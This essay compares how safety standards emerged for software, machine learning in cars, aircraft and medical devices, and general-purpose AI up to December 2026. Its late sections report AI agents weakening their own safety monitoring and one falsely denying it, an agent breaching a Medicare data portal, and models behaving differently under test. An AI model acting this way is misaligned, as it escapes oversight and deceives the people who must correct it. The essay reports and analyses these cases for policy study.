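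Thomas Birkland's work on natural disasters helps to explain why attention often fails to produce prevention. A 1988 American law gave states federal money for reducing future damage only after a disaster, as a percentage of the money for repairs. Experts wanted the work done before disasters happened. Birkland writes in *Lessons of Disaster* that this programme made up less than 2% of general disaster relief spending between 1988 and mid-1996, although a later study found that every dollar spent on mitigation brought four dollars in benefits.

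After a disaster, officials and residents concentrate on relief and rebuilding. Their interest in prevention then fades, and technical experts have to keep raising the subject. In 1997 the federal emergency agency started Project Impact, which helped communities prepare for disasters. The Bush administration ended it in 2001 because it considered the programme ineffective. Supporters had little firm evidence that it worked, because it was new and few disasters had tested it.

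Software safety has a similar problem, since few people outside the field care about it between accidents. But unlike the experts Birkland describes, software safety experts can write a voluntary standard themselves, without persuading a legislature to spend money or restrict anyone. This may be the main reason accidents mattered less for software standards than for boiler laws. Public anger after an accident can win votes for a law, but it does little to help a committee reach the technical agreement a standard needs.

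### Rules made in a hurry

A quick response to a disaster can also be a bad one. Coglianese and Carrigan (2012), in *Oversight in Hindsight*, warn against assuming that a disaster proves the rules have failed. According to The Regulatory Review's summary of their argument, *Assessing Regulations in the Wake of Disaster* (2013), lawmakers often act on incomplete facts, see the event through their existing ideology, or revive pet projects that have little to do with it. The resulting reforms can contribute to later disasters.

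They also point out that any rule short of a ban leaves some risk. Suppose a country permits an activity with a 1% chance of disaster each year because it values the benefits. The chance of at least one disaster in 30 years is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%. If one happens, the rule may still be working as intended, so investigators have to find out whether the risk was higher than people had believed or the country was unlucky.

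American steamboat law supports the warning about haste. Congress passed the ineffective 1838 law months after the *Moselle* exploded. The more successful 1852 law also followed a run of disasters, but it drew on 14 years of experience with the first law's weaknesses. The 1938 drug law also drew on several years of earlier argument. These few examples suggest that an accident is more likely to produce a good rule if someone has already worked out most of what the rule should be.

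Waiting for a full investigation can also cause harm, as it did to the later Therac-25 patients. One compromise is a quick rule with an expiry date. The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Breakdown in the United States* reports that Roberta Romano recommends such sunset clauses for financial laws passed in a crisis, so that legislators have to reconsider the laws once they have calmed down. Safety regulators could likewise quickly require a simple safeguard, such as the hardware interlock the FDA demanded for the Therac-25, and review the requirement once a fuller standard is ready.

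### What else was pushing

The strongest candidate explanation for the shorter lags is an approval regime that stops companies from selling a product until a regulator accepts the evidence that it is safe. Avionics had such a regime and by far the shortest lag between first use and guidance. Nuclear power also supports this explanation. Engineers began developing computers for reactor protection in about 1975, and the industry had an international software standard 11 years later. Other industrial plants, which used similar technology but didn't need a nuclear licence, waited much longer for a standard.

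But approval before sale does not by itself lead to early software guidance, since neither Europe's approval of car types nor the FDA's review of medical devices produced any. It seems to do so when the regulator has to judge the software itself and a delay would cost the maker money.

Public research money helped in at least two sectors. The FAA and NASA began planning joint work in 1975, and aviation's first guidelines came out seven years later. British government money helped fund the MISRA guidelines, which took only a few years. But governments tend to fund research on problems that already worry them, so the money may partly reflect concern that would have led to guidance anyway.

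Professional and industry groups drafted most of the standards. Every sector had at least one such group, so their existence can't explain why standards came faster in avionics, though without them there might have been no standards.

Borrowing from other sectors mainly affected the content of standards. IEC 61508 drew on American and German documents, and the car industry then adapted IEC 61508. Lee, Wong and Gao (2014), in *Software Safety Standards*, compared the history of DO-178 with two families of military standards, one American and one British, and found common features that industry preferred despite the different settings. Borrowing didn't make standards arrive quickly. The car industry had the longest lag even though it had the most to copy, while avionics had the shortest with little to copy. Borrowing may even have delayed the car standard, because German carmakers took notice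 of IEC 61508 only in 2001 and then found that it didn't fit cars well.

Liability better explains why companies adopted standards than why the standards were written. It gave carmakers a reason to follow ISO 26262 once it existed, but the court cases that made this reason clear came after drafting had begun. Insurers, who wrote the first guidance for American boilers and wiring, don't appear in the usual accounts of the four software standards. One possible reason is that an insurer needs a failure rate to set a premium, and nobody could measure one for highly reliable software.

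### What four cases cannot separate

Avionics differed from the other sectors in several ways at once. It had a strict approval regime, early public research, few manufacturers, and accidents that could kill hundreds of people. Any of these could have shortened the wait, and they probably reinforced one another. Six drivers, each present or absent, can combine in 64 ways, so the four sectors in the table are too few to separate the drivers' effects. The comparisons with nuclear plants and European cars help a little, but these also differ in other ways from the cases they are compared with.

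The four cases are also not fully independent. MISRA's guidelines and ISO 26262 both drew on IEC 61508, so a delay in the industrial standard could easily have delayed the car standard too. Similar lags for industry and cars are therefore weaker evidence of a general pattern than similar lags in two unrelated cases would be.

The comparison also can't rule out accidents as a cause. Avionics moved fastest without a software crash, so a sector doesn't need one to get a standard, but a serious crash in 1975 might still have changed the timetable. All four sectors eventually got a full standard, so they offer no evidence on why another sector might never get one.

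## Machine learning in cars, aircraft and medical devices

DO-178C, ISO 26262 and IEC 62304 assume that people write the software. In machine learning, engineers collect examples, and a training program adjusts a model until it reproduces them. Carmakers and medical device companies sold products containing such models before their industries had agreed how to assure them. Aviation regulators are keeping these models out of critical functions while a standard is being written.

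### Why a pedestrian detector doesn't fit

Suppose a car has to recognise pedestrians in camera images so that it can brake for them. Nobody can write rules that describe every pedestrian, so engineers collect a million street photographs and pay people to mark the pedestrians in them. They feed the photographs to a neural network, a long calculation with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. A training program compares the network's answers with the marks and repeatedly changes the weights slightly to reduce the errors. The engineers then freeze the weights and install the network in the car.

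*Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) describes the same approach for an aircraft system that detects runways. Images replace requirements that nobody could write down in full. This prevents the traceability that DO-178C requires, because no requirement explains why a particular weight is 0.083 rather than 0.084. An assessor can still trace the code that multiplies the weights, but the same code could run a network trained to detect something else.

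Code coverage also fails as a measure of how thoroughly a neural network has been tested. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out that every input exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree, so a single test can give 100% coverage. A photograph of an empty street could be such a test for the detector.

Engineers can measure how often the detector misses pedestrians in photographs that it didn't see in training. If they pick n such pedestrians at random from the conditions the car will meet, the true miss rate r and the measured rate r̂ satisfy, with probability at least 1 − δ:

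|r − r̂| ≤ √(ln(2/δ) ÷ 2n).

With 10,000 pedestrians and 99% confidence, the right-hand side is about 0.016. A detector that misses 1% in the test might therefore miss up to 2.6% on the road. Vidot and colleagues discuss related bounds that use the training data, where the gap also depends on how complex the model is.

More photographs narrow the range, but the formula holds only if the test conditions match the real ones, so results from photographs taken in Arizona may not hold for a snowy night in Oslo. Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues (2024) add in *Landscape of AI safety concerns* that researchers still don't know how detailed a description of the operating conditions must be. Retraining is another problem because it changes the weights. According to Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles*, earlier proofs and validation then no longer apply.

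The detector can also cause harm when nothing is broken. It might miss a person in a dark coat pushing a bicycle because few people like that appeared in the training photographs. The camera, chip and code would all be working as designed, so the failure would not involve the kind of malfunction ISO 26262 covers.

In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) recommend trusting learned components as little as possible and guarding them with simpler systems that engineers can assure by conventional methods, much like the interlock added to the Therac-25. They acknowledge that this is difficult for a car, because a guard that checks whether the road is clear must also detect pedestrians, which usually requires another learned component. They suggest using guards that differ from the systems they check and dividing the operating conditions into small,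 well-defined sets.

### Cars: driver assistance and the Tempe crash

Tesla released its Autopilot driver-assistance system in October 2015. Some earlier camera systems also used learned components, so 2015 is a fairly late date for first use. The driver was supposed to watch the road and take over when necessary. In May 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot hit a lorry crossing a Florida highway, killing the Tesla's driver. NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2017 without finding a defect, because automatic braking systems of that time were not designed to handle crossing traffic reliably.

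On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed what happened:

1. The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at about 44 miles per hour.
2. The software classified her at different moments as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design made no allowance for people crossing away from a marked crossing.
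3. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions when predicting her path. It therefore failed to work out that she was crossing.
4. With 1.2 seconds left, the software recognised the danger. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before acting, to avoid braking for false alarms.
5. The safety driver, who had been looking at a phone, reacted too late.

At 44 miles per hour, a car covers about 110 metres in 5.6 seconds, and hard braking could have stopped it in about 30 metres. The NTSB named the driver's inattention as the probable cause and also criticised Uber's safety management. Only part of the failure came from perception. Discarding the positions and waiting a second were ordinary design decisions that engineers could have questioned in a conventional hazard analysis. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while its system was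 driving.

### What ISO 21448 adds to ISO 26262

ISO 21448 deals with harm from systems that work as designed but not well enough. A preliminary edition came out in January 2019, ten months after the Tempe crash, when work on it was already well under way. The full edition followed in 2022. A company applying it to the pedestrian detector would go through roughly these steps:

1. Engineers specify what the detector should do and where its limits lie.
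2. They look for "triggering conditions", such as low sun, dark clothing or a person partly hidden by a bicycle.
3. They reduce the risk, perhaps by adding a radar or by limiting the car's speed at night.
4. They test the detector in the dangerous conditions they know about.
5. They search for unknown ones through simulation, random variation and long drives on real roads.
6. They judge whether the remaining risk meets criteria set in advance, and keep monitoring the cars after sale.

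The fifth step has no real equivalent in ISO 26262, where engineers grade each hazard they have identified. Under ISO 21448, they can't list all the failures at the start, because the danger comes from situations nobody has thought of. The standard therefore has no levels of its own and leaves much of the decision about acceptable risk to the company.

Road testing alone can't settle that decision. Road crashes in the United States kill roughly 1.2 people per 100 million miles driven. Showing with 99% confidence that automated cars do no worse would take about 380 million miles without a death, and a major software update could restart the count.

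UL 4600, published in April 2020, covers vehicles that operate without a human driver. It comes from the organisation that grew out of William Merrill's electrical laboratory, and its principal author was Philip Koopman, who had testified against Toyota. A company using the standard has to write a safety case, have it independently assessed and, after launch, track indicators that would reveal a wrong assumption. UL 4600 includes long lists of hazards and pitfalls for the safety case to address, but it does not set a minimum level of driving performance.

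In November 2024 Ullrich and colleagues judged that car standards covered data and the whole life of a system less well than general AI standards did. ISO/PAS 8800, published the next month, fills part of this gap. It covers AI components in road vehicles, including their safety requirements, their datasets and the argument that they are safe enough. It is a "publicly available specification", which needs less agreement than a full international standard.

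### The Cruise case

Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public around Phoenix in October 2020. No driver could take over, so this is the clearest date for when learned components first had a safety role in cars. Cruise, owned by General Motors, later ran a similar service in San Francisco.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked but hit her, then stopped. Its software misidentified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over, as it was designed to do after a side impact, and dragged her about 20 feet.

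Pulling over after a minor collision is normally sensible, so the risk of dragging someone while doing so was easy to miss. UL 4600 and the full edition of ISO 21448 already existed, but neither was compulsory. Three weeks after the dragging, California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because it believed the company had withheld information about the incident. Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they responded after a crash. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024.

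### Medical devices: a test of accuracy and a plan for change

The FDA's list of AI-enabled devices begins in 1995 with PAPNET, which used neural networks to pick out suspicious cells on cervical smear slides for a person to examine. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first device to give a diagnostic result without a clinician interpreting the image. It checks photographs of the retina for eye disease caused by diabetes and indicates whether the clinic should refer the patient to a specialist.

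The company tested IDx-DR on 900 patients at ten primary care sites. The system correctly identified 87.4% of those with more than mild disease and 89.5% of those without it. It missed about one diseased patient in eight, a failure rate that would be unacceptable in an autopilot. But an imperfect test can still help the many people with diabetes who don't get their eyes examined at all. Verifying such a modest target also takes few patients. About 200 of those tested had the disease, enough to establish the detection rate to within about five percentage points.

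By July 2025, the FDA's list of AI-enabled medical devices had more than 1,200 entries, most for radiology. Nearly all reached the market after their manufacturers showed that they were substantially equivalent to an existing device, the same route that the Therac-25 took. IDx-DR had no similar device to be compared with, so it went through a separate route for new kinds of device.

Companies want to keep retraining their models after launch as they collect more data, but a significant change to a device normally needs a new FDA submission, which discourages frequent improvement. Unreviewed changes are also risky, as the software recalls of the 1990s suggest. The FDA's response is the predetermined change control plan, which it reviews together with the device. The agency first proposed the idea in 2019, Congress gave it explicit authority in 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance in December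 2024.

If the pedestrian detector were a medical device, its plan would have three parts:

- **The changes.** The company might propose to retrain the detector with more night photographs, without altering its purpose.
- **The method.** The plan would explain how the company will collect the data, retrain the model and test it. For example, the company might release a new version only if it misses fewer pedestrians at night and no more by day.
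- **The impact.** The company would assess the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together.

Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the company can make these changes without another submission. Other changes generally go through the normal process. Under ISO 26262 and DO-178C, engineers work out what a change affects and repeat the relevant checks. For a learned model, though, any weight may change and the effects are hard to predict, so the FDA settles the tests and the pass mark beforehand. The guidance is much narrower than either standard and doesn't explain how to develop a safe model from the start.

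### Aircraft: guidance before use

In 2019, EUROCAE and its American counterpart SAE set up a joint committee on AI in aviation. The committee's first document, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), analyzed the gaps in existing standards. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first guidance on machine learning in December 2021, before it had approved any such system for aircraft.

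In the second issue of its guidance, from March 2024, EASA said it would initially reject learned components that contain items at software levels A or B, the two strictest. Its reasons were that there is little operational experience and no accepted way to meet some of the objectives at those levels. A company also may not assign a lower level to an item inside a learned component on the grounds that the rest of the component protects it.

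The committee's main standard, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, has the same ceiling of level C. According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the draft covers only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. Suppose a helicopter maker adapts the pedestrian detector to help crews find casualties during a rescue. Under EASA's guidance and the draft standard, it would have to:

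1. define what the detector must find, and at what heights and in what light and weather;
2. show that its photographs cover those conditions and that their labels are correct;
3. record how it produced each version of the model, from the raw data to the final training run;
4. test the model on separate data, including noisy images, and estimate how well the results will carry over to new ones;
5. install the frozen model on the helicopter's computer and show that it still performs as well as it did in training;
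6. apply DO-178C to the ordinary software that runs it.

The third step still includes traceability, but an auditor traces a model back to its data instead of tracing code back to a requirement. Measuring performance on separate data serves the same purpose as code coverage in DO-178C. The fifth step is necessary because engineers train models on powerful computers and may have to simplify them for the smaller ones on board.

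Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the American FAA worries the draft concentrates on how companies develop a model and too little on how the finished model performs. Fenton and Neil made a similar complaint about software standards in 1998. The FAA wants measurements of the installed model, such as its expected error, the confidence in that figure, and how much a small change in the input alters the output. This is reasonable at level C, where the tolerable failure rate is 10⁻⁵ per flight hour. At level A, the measurements would have the same limits as any other test.

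The FAA has started with individual cases. Collins Aerospace, where Cofer works, proposed a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude. The pilot decides whether to follow the advice, so the function is only level D. Collins documented the network's design, training data and test results, and the FAA agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the existing rules.

The standard is late. The first SAE ballot closed in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and at that point the committee was aiming to publish in June 2026. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December. The document showing how to apply the standard to real uses has been delayed by a year, to June 2027.

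EASA's rules are also unfinished. In November 2025 it proposed specifications for trustworthy AI, partly to meet the EU AI Act. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the comment period closed in March and that EASA had not yet responded by September. A second proposal will adapt the general rules to particular areas of aviation. EASA (2026) has also released a draft third issue of its guidance, extending it to systems that may operate with no person present.

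### The waits so far

The table counts time up to December 2026. The "first guidance" for cars is the preliminary edition of ISO 21448. For medical devices, it is a set of ten principles that American, Canadian and British regulators published in 2021.

| Sector | First use | First safety role | First guidance | Wait for a full standard since first use | Wait since first safety role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
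| Cars | 2015 | 2020 | 2019 | 11 years so far | 6 years so far |
| Medical devices | 1995 | 2018 | 2021 | 31 years so far | 8 years so far |
| Aircraft | 2025 at the earliest | None yet at levels A or B | 2021 | 1 year at most so far | Not started |

If ISO/PAS 8800 counts as a full standard, the waits for cars lasted nine and four years. It is too new to tell whether the industry will generally apply it. The 31-year figure for medical devices greatly overstates the exposure, because a person checked the results for most of that time. The aircraft date is uncertain because Bezzecchi and colleagues, writing in 2025, expected the first European approvals by the end of that year.

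Aircraft need approval before use and American cars do not, which explains much of the difference between them, as it did with earlier software. Aviation can also wait for standards more easily, because airliners already fly and land without machine learning, whereas nobody has built a practical driverless taxi without it. Waiting still has drawbacks, and Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that separate American and European requirements could make useful systems too expensive to certify.

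Aviation started early, but the drafting has been slow. If ED-324 appears on 31 December, it will have taken about seven years, longer than any version of DO-178. The committee has not yet agreed on any guidance for levels A and B.

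## General-purpose AI from 2022 to December 2026

Engineers can define what counts as a mistake for a pedestrian detector because it does one task. This is harder for the model behind ChatGPT, which answers medical questions, writes software and plans holidays, because its maker can't list all its uses in advance. Governments and companies produced guidance on assuring such models within about a year of ChatGPT's launch, but four years after the launch there is still no full standard.

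### When the clock starts

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Businesses could already pay for access to large language models, but few people outside the field had used one, so 2022 is the most sensible choice for the year of first use.

The first safety role is harder to date. A chatbot's user reads its answer and decides what to do with it, so the user is in principle a backup, as the pilot was for an early autopilot. Users are often poor backups, because people tend to ask for medical advice when they don't know the answer themselves. An agent is a model that acts on its own, for example by browsing the web, running programs or sending email. No one approves each action, so most steps have no human backup. OpenAI and Anthropic released such agents in early 2025, and ordinary consumers took them up in 2026. 2025 is therefore the best available date for a safety role, although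 an agent is still more likely to damage data than to injure anyone.

### Four kinds of guidance

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American government agency, published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, eight weeks after ChatGPT appeared. NIST had been working on it since 2021, so the short gap was partly a coincidence. The framework divides risk management into four parts, called govern, map, measure and manage. A company with a chatbot for patients, for example, would put someone in charge of its risks, work out who could be hurt, measure how often the answers are wrong and decide what to do about it. The framework is voluntary and lets the company decide what error rate is tolerable. An outsider could confirm that the company had measured its errors, but could not use the framework to show that an error rate of 2% was too high.

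ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, and independent certification bodies audit companies against it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, obtained a certificate in January 2025. The auditor checks that the company assesses risks and keeps records, but doesn't test the models.

Developers also wrote their own frameworks. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. These frameworks work a little like integrity levels, since more dangerous capabilities require stricter safeguards. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic could no longer rule out that a new model would substantially help someone with basic training to make a biological weapon, so it released the model with tighter security and filters against misuse. But each company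 chooses its own thresholds, judges whether a model has reached them and can rewrite the policy. Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause development in February 2026. Critics cited that decision in a November statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company".

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI came out in July 2025. Its safety chapter, which covers the most capable models, requires companies that sign to assess risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control, test each model and send the results to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. They must normally use independent evaluators too, unless they can't find qualified ones. Most of the large Western developers signed, but Meta refused.

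| Guidance | What someone can check | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| NIST framework (January 2023) | Whether a company has considered each topic | The company, or anyone it invites |
| ISO/IEC 42001 (December 2023) | Whether a management system exists and staff follow it | Certification bodies |
| Developers' frameworks (from September 2023) | Whether a company kept its own promises | Mostly the company, plus outsiders it admits |
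| EU code (July 2025) | Whether a signatory assessed the listed risks and reported on them | The AI Office, with power to fine since August 2026 |

Even the EU code is hard to check in places. One commitment requires companies to allocate four responsibilities for risk: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published 15 months after the code, is entirely about how to interpret that commitment. It offers a detailed checklist, the kind of help that DO-178's users also had to wait for.

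### A law waiting for its standards

Under the EU's AI Act, by contrast, the law states general duties and harmonised standards supply the technical detail. The European Commission proposed the Act in 2021. The Act's strictest duties short of a ban fall on "high-risk" uses. Examples in the Commission's overview, *AI Act*, include scoring exams, sorting job applications and assisting in robotic surgery. The law therefore protects people's rights as well as their safety.

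Under the Act, a company that sells a program for sorting CVs must manage the program's risks, train it on suitable data and reach an appropriate level of accuracy. The Act doesn't specify what level is appropriate for sorting CVs, so the company needs a standard or legal advice to determine it.

In May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law, the Commission asked two private bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act*, a timeline by its research service, records that they missed the first deadline, in April 2025. The Commission extended it to August, and they missed that too. The extension was unrealistic when the Commission made it in June, because CEN and CENELEC had told Euronews (2025) in April that the work would run into 2026.

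Part of the difficulty was technical. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, point to AI's random behaviour, its dependence on data and the immaturity of methods for evaluating it. A model may give a different answer when asked the same question again, so even a pass-or-fail test needs a rule about how many attempts count. The subject was also new to the committees. The European Commission (2025) acknowledged that adding fundamental rights to a product safety law might look like a new challenge. Fairness in a CV sorter is harder to standardise than a toaster's voltage limit because people disagree about what is fair, and some of that disagreement is political.

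Hundreds of experts on the committees also had heated debates over working methods, participation rules and governance, according to Smith's *Navigating the AI Act standards maze*. Smith, who chairs a consortium on AI quality, sees a conflict between meeting the legal deadline and getting the technical content right.

In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC took what they called exceptional measures. According to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts, aiming to make the standards available by the end of 2026. A draft could also skip the final vote if it did well in its public enquiry, when national bodies comment and vote.

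### Moving the deadline

The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk uses were due to start in August 2026. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them in its Digital Omnibus package. Under its proposal, the duties would start once standards and other support were ready, or by fixed dates at the latest. Parliament and the member states kept the delay but set fixed start dates instead, according to the law firm A&O Shearman (2026). Parliament approved the resulting law in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament press release, *AI Act*, 2026).

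The result was the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which took effect on 27 July, six days before many of the duties would have begun.

| High-risk AI | Original start | New start | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in the Act, such as sorting CVs | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as lifts | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

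Machinery is now regulated separately. The Commission has to add matching AI requirements to the machinery law, and these must also apply by August 2028.

### One cited standard

By December 2026 the EU had cited one harmonised standard for the AI Act, EN 18286, which covers quality management. According to Digital Policy Alert (2026), CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July and the EU cited it in the Official Journal on 14 October. The citation came 41 months after the Commission's request.

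ISO/IEC 42001 already covered the management of AI, but it mainly helps an organisation pursue its own objectives. According to its *General FAQ*, the European Commission wanted a new standard focused on complying with the Act. A CV-sorting company that follows the new standard, EN 18286, gets the presumption of conformity for its quality management system, but not for its program's accuracy or training data, because the standards for those are still in development.

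The most important missing standard is probably prEN 18228, on risk management. Work on it began in April 2024, and Germany's consultation ran from 11 September to 11 November 2026, according to *AI Risk Management* (2026), a page by the German standards body DIN. It will therefore almost certainly miss the end-of-2026 target. EN 18286 took about a year from the start of its public enquiry to its citation. At the same pace, prEN 18228 would be cited around September 2027, leaving companies about three months to apply it.

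DIN notes that the draft requires companies to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but doesn't specify acceptable levels. Two makers of CV-screening software could therefore choose quite different error rates and both comply. IEC 61508 also left others to decide how much risk was tolerable, but it converted the agreed figure into a safety integrity level.

The number of published documents overstates Europe's progress on AI assurance standards. A factsheet from Portail Qualité, Luxembourg's official quality site, lists 18 published documents from the European AI committee and 35 in development. The published ones include technical reports and a standard on the competence of professional AI ethicists, which don't give a company a way to show that its product complies.

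Drafting of standards for general-purpose models themselves hasn't started. According to Parliament's timeline, as of October 2026 the Commission had not requested any and was pointing companies to the code of practice. The code can help a company demonstrate compliance, but the 2026 regulation confirms that such codes give no presumption of conformity.

### Who writes the standards

CEN and CENELEC, which are private organisations, write the standards that will determine much of what the Act requires in practice. *Making digital regulation work*, published on the OECD's AI policy site, argues that large multinational companies, often from outside Europe, dominate the committees, while small firms have much less influence. Large companies can afford to send staff to years of meetings. They also know the most about building the systems, so a committee without them would probably write a worse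 standard.

In July 2025 a non-governmental organisation complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration in EU institutions. It argued that the Commission had done too little to make the standard-setting process transparent, inclusive and accountable. The Commission had earlier said that it wasn't responsible for the content of the standards or how the standards bodies produced them, and could only endorse the results or refuse to.

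On 25 November 2026, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, found no maladministration by the European Commission (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). She was satisfied that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies to account and that it reviewed the substance of standards before approving them. But she suggested ways for the Commission to encourage more openness, and published the request two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

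Her suggestions are hard to reconcile with the measures of October 2025. A small drafting group and one fewer vote save time but give outsiders fewer chances to see and influence the text. If the Commission wants both speed and openness, publishing drafts and comments for free would be a cheap first step. Reading the German edition of the risk management draft costs at least €173.40.

### For and against the delay

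The regulation's main reasons for the postponement are that the standards and the national authorities meant to supervise companies were both late. Applying the duties anyway would have raised costs and led countries to interpret them differently. A CV-sorting company might have paid consultants to guess what "appropriate" accuracy meant, then paid again if the standard defined it differently. *Creating Competitive AI Act Standards*, a position paper from Germany's digital industry association Bitkom, had asked for a 24-month postponement, which was longer than the one granted.

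However, the Act never made its duties conditional on standards, which are voluntary. Some duties, such as keeping records and letting a person override the system, are also fairly clear as written. The case for delay is much stronger for the accuracy and robustness duties, which have no agreed test. The EU could have postponed only those duties, though companies would then have had to comply in stages.

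The delay also exempts some products sold after it ends. If a company has sold one unit of a high-risk system before the duties start, it can keep selling that model without meeting them, as long as the design stays the same. A CV sorter launched in November 2027 could stay on the market for years under this exemption. This gives companies a reason to launch early and then avoid significant improvements. ISO 26262 had a similar exemption for cars already in development.

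Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the EU AI Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive, while other critics want stricter rules. Raposo also criticizes the EU for giving itself more time instead of fixing those demands.

Fixed dates were a better choice than the Commission's original proposal, which tied the start of the duties to the readiness of the standards. Under that proposal, each month of delay in drafting could have postponed the duties by a month, up to the limit, and some of the companies with experts on the drafting committees would have benefited. But a fixed date only works if companies believe it will hold. Companies that prepared for August 2026 spent money that their competitors didn't, and they may be slower to prepare for December 2027.

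### Checking from outside

An outside reviewer can test a model, examine the developer's evidence, or do both. As Butler and Finelli explained for older software, confirming a very low failure rate by testing takes a great many runs. Showing with 99% confidence that an agent does serious harm in no more than one in 100,000 tasks takes about 460,000 test runs without serious harm. At that rate, an agent given a million tasks a day would still cause serious harm about ten times a day. The tests must also resemble real use, and some models behave differently when they detect a test.

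The best example of examining the evidence is a review that METR, an independent evaluation group, published on 20 October 2026. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims their developers didn't intend. METR's best guess was that this was right. However, its agreement rested mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or training, and that argument weakens as models become more capable.

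METR could not confirm much beyond that. It called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than outside readers would conclude from the published report.

In Rushby's terms, Anthropic had supplied a claim, some evidence and an argument, and METR, a competent reviewer, had found the argument incomplete. That is more than most AI developers offer, and more than AECL offered for the Therac-25. But METR had no power to stop a release, whereas an aircraft maker has to satisfy the reviewer before its aircraft can carry passengers. METR also needed Anthropic's permission to see the evidence, and it published its findings three months after the date the claim referred to.

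The AI auditing profession is at an early stage. In January 2026, AVERI, a non-profit founded by the former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage, proposed four "AI Assurance Levels", which range from a brief review with limited access to continuous checking that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. The levels grade how far people can trust an audit, rather than how safe a model must be. Government institutes in Britain and the United States also test some models before release, by agreement with the developers.

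American state laws have mostly required disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. A company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation, including failing to follow its own framework. This gives the voluntary frameworks some legal force, although a company can still set itself lenient requirements. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, is similar, with a 72-hour limit for reporting incidents. Neither law requires an independent audit. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required one, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

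### Incidents and the rules they changed

By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune. In June one agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government didn't learn of it until September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

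On 20 October, OpenAI described two cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI thought this might be harmless over-persistence but admitted it had no satisfying explanation.

Nineteen is a minimum, because it includes only what OpenAI noticed and chose to publish. Medical devices had a similar reporting problem in the 1980s. A company that publishes nothing may look safer than OpenAI.

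None of the 19 cases appears to have changed a rule so far, although Information Age reported in November that Australia was planning tighter ones after the Medicare breach. Other harms have changed the law:

- **Chatbots and suicide.** California passed a law on companion chatbots in October 2025, after parents had blamed chatbots for the suicides of teenagers. Operators must have a procedure for responding when a user talks about suicide. Legislators had introduced the bill that January, and a further death helped it along.
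- **Faked nude images.** The 2026 EU regulation bans AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent. The Commission's proposal didn't include the ban. Parliament and the member states added it after users of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, had made such images in large numbers. It has applied since 2 December 2026.

The EU ban includes a small assurance requirement. A general image generator is legal if its maker takes "reasonable and adequate" measures against such images. The measures must demonstrably prevent the images or sufficiently reduce their likelihood. The regulation lists possible measures, such as filters and refusal training, but gives no figure for "sufficiently", so a regulator will have to judge each case.

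Both laws came quickly because the harm, such as a chatbot encouraging suicide, was easy to recognise. It is much harder to agree on how a company should show that its agent won't disable its own monitoring.

### Is there a full standard?

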